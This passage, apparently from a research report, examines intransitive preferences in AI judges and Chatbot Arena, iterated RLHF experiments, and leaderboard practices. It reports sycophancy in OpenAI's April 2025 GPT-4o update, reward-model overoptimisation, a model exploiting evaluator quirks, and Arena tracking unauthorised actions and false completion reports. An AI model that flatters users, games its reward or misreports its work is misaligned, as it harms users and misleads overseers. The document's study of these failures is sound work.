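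*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that the Arena results for three chatbots, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy, violate transitivity. Another chatbot beats all the others, so the violation wouldn't affect a developer looking for the best one. A single violation is also weak evidence when researchers can search through many groups of three. If three chatbots are equally good, their observed results will form a cycle by chance about a quarter of the time.

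Outside AI, *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) uses data on elections, games and jokes to fit models that allow cycles. In the strongest fitted three-way cycle, the weakest win had a probability of 0.59. The highest possible value is 0.618 for independent quantities and 2/3 for voters, so real cycles may be much milder than constructed ones.

We can't infer how common preference cycles are from the ones on which Zhang and colleagues tested their General Preference Model. They built these cycles by switching criteria, for example comparing A with B on honesty, B with C on helpfulness and C with A on honesty again, and then kept only the sets of answers that formed a cycle.

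Scores can also mispredict how a new version of a model will do against its predecessor, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines 1.8 million Arena votes and finds that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. If this factor applies to the log-odds, a predicted win rate of 60% becomes about 64%. The paper attributes this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small change can give a new version a clear win. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, so the effect doesn't depend on cycles.

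Finding no significant cycle doesn't show that there isn't one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by assuming that the majority preferences are intransitive and checking whether the votes rule that out. By Toyoda's formula, if the stronger option gets two thirds of the votes in every pair, it takes about 38 votes per pair to conclude at the 5% level that the preferences are transitive. If the stronger option gets 55%, it takes about 420. The test also requires votes on every pair. The 32 chatbots in the Arena analysis make 496 pairs, of which only 74 had enough votes to be included.

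### Cycles among AI judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than asking people. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on answers from 20 models to the requests in AlpacaEval. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer.

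Any average between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie. Under this rule, the judge is non-transitive if it prefers A to B but calls both equal to C. Without the rule there are almost no ties, so nearly all the remaining violations are cycles. This table shows the share of requests with a violation.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
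|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best model well ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Best two close, third well behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

A judge that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo produced far fewer, mostly among models of similar quality, where choosing the wrong one probably matters least.

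GPT-3.5-Turbo had a low rate of cycles, but it was not a reliable judge. On more than 96% of requests, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that after they averaged its verdicts over both orders, other fixed biases decided the result, such as a preference for long answers. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, because it ranks answers consistently by length, regardless of their quality.

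### Answer order

When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closely matched models, its verdicts formed cycles on 23 of 805 requests. It gave the same verdict on each pair in both orders for 217 requests, and only one of these produced a cycle. The other 22 cycles came from the 588 requests where order changed at least one verdict. Order may not have caused these cycles, since these may also be the requests where the answers are hardest to tell apart.

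Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but not more transitive. The number of requests without an order effect rose from 217 to 301, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are close. If so, its choices would resemble the data Zhang and colleagues constructed.

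*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) also separates the two sources of inconsistency. It keeps only the groups of three summaries on which an AI judge gives the same verdicts in both presentation orders. In each of eight test conditions, at most 1.7% of these groups contained a cycle, and four conditions had none. The samples are small, and according to the paper, finding no cycles in 117 groups is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. The filter also removes the comparisons on which the judge is least certain, so the rate for all comparisons could be higher.

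*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher rates for AI judges assessing long answers to questions. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises the wider literature as showing that intransitivity is common, varies with the model and task, and is worse for weaker judges.

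A judge that forms cycles in only a small share of three-answer groups can still produce a cycle on most requests if there are many answers to compare. Ten answers form 120 groups of three, so a judge with a 1% rate produces an average of 1.2 cycles per request. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) therefore measures both the average share of groups that form a cycle and the share of documents with at least one.

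Random errors may not explain all the inconsistency that remains after correcting for presentation order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether a language model's choices could come from one ranking plus independent noise. If so, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other two choices. After controlling for presentation order, labels and prompts, the researchers found significant violations for every model and dataset. These violations don't always involve a cycle, but several rankings predicted the choices better than one did.

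*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reaches a similar result with pairs of short descriptions of moral wrongs. Even with the order balanced, no single ranking could represent many of the models' judgements. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies two methods from the dispute over Tversky's gambles to language models: Tversky's majority standard and the changing-rankings model of Regenwetter and colleagues.

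### Effects on rankings of models

AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rates against one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the opponent and got 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

Yet the overall win rates contained no cycle. The rankings changed because the sizes of the win rates were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so if a single score captured each model's strength, the two would do equally well against any third model. Against Claude 3 Opus, however, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%.

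When the judge saw each pair in both orders, cycles on individual requests were too rare to produce a cycle in the totals. When the researchers used one judgement per pair in a random order, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. This cycle came from the switch to a single judgement per pair, though a developer who found it might blame the judge's preferences.

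Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores brought the ranking closer to the one from human votes in Chatbot Arena. With a correction for answer length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. This agrees with the earlier finding that scores are more reliable when the data cover all pairs. But the correlation measures agreement with votes, so the improvement isn't evidence that the ranking is closer to a ranking by average utility.

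### Cycles without a measure of utility

These studies show that giving each option a single score doesn't exactly fit some judges' choices. Almost none of the studies measured average utility, so they don't show that it fell.

The gambles come closest, since we know what each one pays on average. A person with the reverse cycle in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment switches from Z to X to Y, and the average prize falls from £12.33 to £11 to £10. The same person then prefers Z to Y, which brings the average back up. But money isn't utility, and a cautious person could reasonably prefer a certain £10 to a gamble that usually pays £5. If someone's preferences form a cycle at a single moment, no utility function can reproduce them, so we would need evidence other than their choices to judge whether switching made them worse off.

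The Chatbot Arena votes don't measure utility, so a cycle among chatbots wouldn't show whether average utility had changed. The lack of a cycle among Xu and colleagues' 20 models also doesn't rule out a fall like the one in the fixed-minority example.

A study could measure both cycles and utility by asking the same people to compare every pair of chatbot versions and answer Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay question for each pair. It would be cheaper to have a language model estimate what each person would pay, but *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that such estimates were too inconsistent for one utility function to summarise. If they were consistent, a person who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another would need to be paid about $10 to swap the first for the second.

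## Successive models: training experiments and public releases

Votes on existing chatbots can't show what happens when a developer trains each new chatbot on votes about the last one. Researchers can study this by replacing the human judges with a scoring model and treating its scores as the truth. After each round of training, they can check whether the new chatbot scores higher than the last.

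### Four rounds of RLHF with a known score

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such an experiment with small language models. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The chatbot had 410 million parameters, and the reward models that trained it had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

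1. The latest chatbot wrote two answers to each of 1,000 requests.
2. The gold model picked the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers fitted a new small reward model to these choices.
4. They trained the chatbot to score highly on the small reward model, and used the gold model to check its answers to 2,000 other requests.

A chatbot can learn to exploit a small reward model's mistakes, which is called overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score improved early in training but dropped below zero once the chatbot had moved far from its starting point.

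Later rounds reduced the problem. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the chatbot from its original version each time. With this method, the gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the gold score rose. The gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores also did not show part of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two scores and found that the distributions diverged again late in every round.

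The gold score didn't recover when the researchers kept training the previous round's chatbot instead of restarting. That chatbot overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this partly to its answers becoming less varied after so much training. Neither a cycle nor a failure to measure how much people care caused the result.

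These results count against the general expectation that repeated rounds of comparisons make a chatbot worse. New comparisons cover the chatbot's current answers, so they can correct the reward model's latest mistakes. But the experiment doesn't test what happens when a developer adopts each version because it beats the last. Both answers in a pair came from the same chatbot, and the researchers didn't require a new chatbot to beat its predecessor.

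### Simulated users who disagree

The gold model gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent users who want different things. If researchers repeated the experiment with the fixed-minority example and used average utility as the gold score, the gold model would score option 0 above option 1, although two thirds of users prefer option 1. The misleading votes would therefore never enter the data.

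If the researchers instead fitted the gold model to pooled votes, its scores would rise while average utility fell, and they would record the decline as an improvement.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a user can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style all at once. Suppose three successive updates each follow a 70% majority on one of these features. If people's tastes on the three features are unrelated, about 66% of users lose at least once, but only about 3% lose every time. If the same people are in the minority on all three, 30% lose every time, as user 3 does in the fixed-minority example. Each update wins 70% of votes in both cases, so the win rates don't show whether the losses are spread across users or fall on the same people.

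An experiment can show this if it scores each group separately. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) randomly split a set of film reviews to simulate a majority and a minority with different preferences. It gave a language model shortened reviews and measured average scores and win rates for both groups. Its method raised the minority's average score, and also raised the majority's at every minority share tested. When both groups' averages rise, the overall average rises too, whatever the sizes of the groups.

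The paper also warns that a higher win rate may mean that a model favours the majority at the minority's expense. But it compares training methods, not successive versions of a model, so it doesn't show whether the minority's losses build up. Researchers could test this by adding a separate gold model for each group to Wolf and colleagues' experiment, adopting a new chatbot only if it won most of the pooled votes against the last one, and tracking the average of the groups' gold scores.

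### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI has described an update that users favoured but the company soon withdrew. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the company's tests didn't prevent the release.

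OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the result. The April update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

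Before a release, OpenAI usually gives the new model to a small group of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use the model. Users seemed to like this update, and most of the company's other evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users.

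By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

This resembles the constructed sequences because OpenAI relied on signs that users liked the new version, and these didn't measure how much each user gained or lost. Many users could have gained slightly while a few suffered serious harm. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that a single default personality can't suit them all.

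Rare harms would have to be very large to outweigh widespread small gains. Suppose 60% of users gained 1 unit of utility, 0.1% were seriously harmed and the rest were unaffected. Average utility would fall only if the harmed users lost more than 600 units each on average. With 500 million users, 0.1% is 500,000 people, but a trial with 10,000 users would include only about ten harmed users. OpenAI's accounts include no figures for gains or losses, so we can't tell from them whether average utility fell.

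The update could also have been worse on average for a single user, for example if its rare bad answers did more harm than its many slightly better ones did good. An answer that supports a user's plan may please them slightly if the plan is harmless but do great damage if it is dangerous.

In its first account, OpenAI gives a different explanation. It says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If so, approval was a poor guide to benefit. A user might enjoy a flattering answer and later regret the decision it led to. Asking how strongly the user prefers that answer wouldn't help, because the user misjudges its value. If users share this misjudgment, even a unanimous vote could favour the worse version.

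Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes a similar problem, a model exploiting quirks in its evaluators to make its answers look better without improving them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot, so their recorded choices may not reflect what they want even at the time. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so replacing comparisons with ratings doesn't solve this problem.

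The episode isn't evidence of a cycle, because it involved only two versions and OpenAI changed its mind about them after seeing more evidence. The company has since promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour, even when user tests look good.

### Pairing and ranking on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) publicly records which models win votes. Its leaderboard can change quickly. A version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini took the lead on 21 November. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rapid changes suggest developers were testing several versions at once.

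LMArena fits Bradley–Terry scores to visitors' votes and rescales them so that a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. Its published ranking code can also adjust for an answer's style.

Some models appear in battles much more often than others. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found that individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. An older LMArena policy gave the ten highest-scoring models a sampling weight of 3 and the best model from each of the top ten providers a weight of 1. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve visitors' experience.

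Gölz and colleagues apply their distortion results to this leaderboard. They define a model's usability as its average utility for a random user and task. Because the site fits scores the same way RLHF does, its top model is subject to the same worst-case losses, which can be unlimited for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. They find this concerning because the site showed new and highly ranked models more often. They leave open whether this biases the rankings in practice and whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would do better.

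Arena has partly addressed the concern. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced a method in July 2025 that gives less weight to votes from more frequent battles. This would help in the rotating example, where too many comparisons between neighbouring options put the scores in the wrong order, but not in the fixed-minority example.

Arena says this reweighting makes its scores unbiased no matter how often it shows each model. That can be true only if the scores are treated as a summary of votes and every relevant pair has some votes.

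### When old models leave

Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series is available. Voters may then never directly compare a new version with those from several releases earlier, so a long cycle of preferences could go unnoticed. But voters also compare a new model with many current rivals, and votes involving retired models still count towards the scores, so the evidence extends beyond neighbouring versions.

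Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the site's 243 public models had almost entirely stopped appearing, although the site's published code listed only 47 as retired. They argue that removals can distort the rankings because visitors' requests change, while a retired model keeps the results it earned on the old mix of requests. For example, the share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

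They illustrated this with a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% of the time on the other. Most of the early battles used the task that favoured B, and the mix then shifted towards the other. Removing D halfway through changed the final ranking, placing B and C too high and A and D too low. The kind of task is hidden context because the scores don't take it into account.

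### Choosing the best of many private versions

A developer can also use Arena to choose which version to release. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. If a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best score, luck alone will tend to make that score too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

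Arena replied that the differences between the identical copies' scores were within normal random error. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high on average. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the site and the paper has several authors at Cohere, which enters models on it.

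New votes remove the effect of luck but not a real advantage in winning votes. Arena considers it useful to help developers find their best models. That is true if votes track average utility, but they don't in the fixed-minority example.

Meta tuned at least one of its entries specifically to win votes. LMArena said in an April 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly available version separately.

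Singh and colleagues also tested how much training on Arena data helps. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. Each version answered 500 difficult Arena requests, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

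| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU knowledge score fell slightly and then partly recovered. The experiment shows that a model can win many more comparisons without improving on a separate test. It doesn't show that users would be worse off, because MMLU doesn't measure average utility. Arena objects that a fixed set of requests and an AI judge don't represent its human votes.

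### Arena's current rules and measures

The current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several private versions, and it requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a score. If a developer tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Every battle must include at least one public model, so two private versions never face each other, and a developer has to compare them through their results against public models.

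Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, said that public models were usually equally likely to appear, though new and leading ones could appear more often. The current version keeps the general rule and allows adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience, but no longer mentions new and leading models.

Arena also corrects for some kinds of hidden context. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into battles. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added both factors to the Bradley–Terry model to stop them distorting the scores. It could do this because it had recorded them, but it can't correct in the same way for a user's unrecorded circumstances.

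Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard called Agent Arena has ranked models on longer tasks, using signals such as file downloads, signs of disapproval and repeated attempts. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. These signals can reveal problems that a vote between two answers misses, but they can also mislead. Until September, one of them measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, and a model that made none earned no credit. Arena now evaluates every turn it can judge.

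None of these signals measures average utility, because they don't put one user's small convenience and another's serious loss on a common scale. Arena's votes can show that a new model beats an older one, and OpenAI's accounts show that a company can come to regret a release that users seemed to like. Neither source provides both head-to-head results and average utility for the same series of models, so they can't show whether average utility fell across a series of winning releases.
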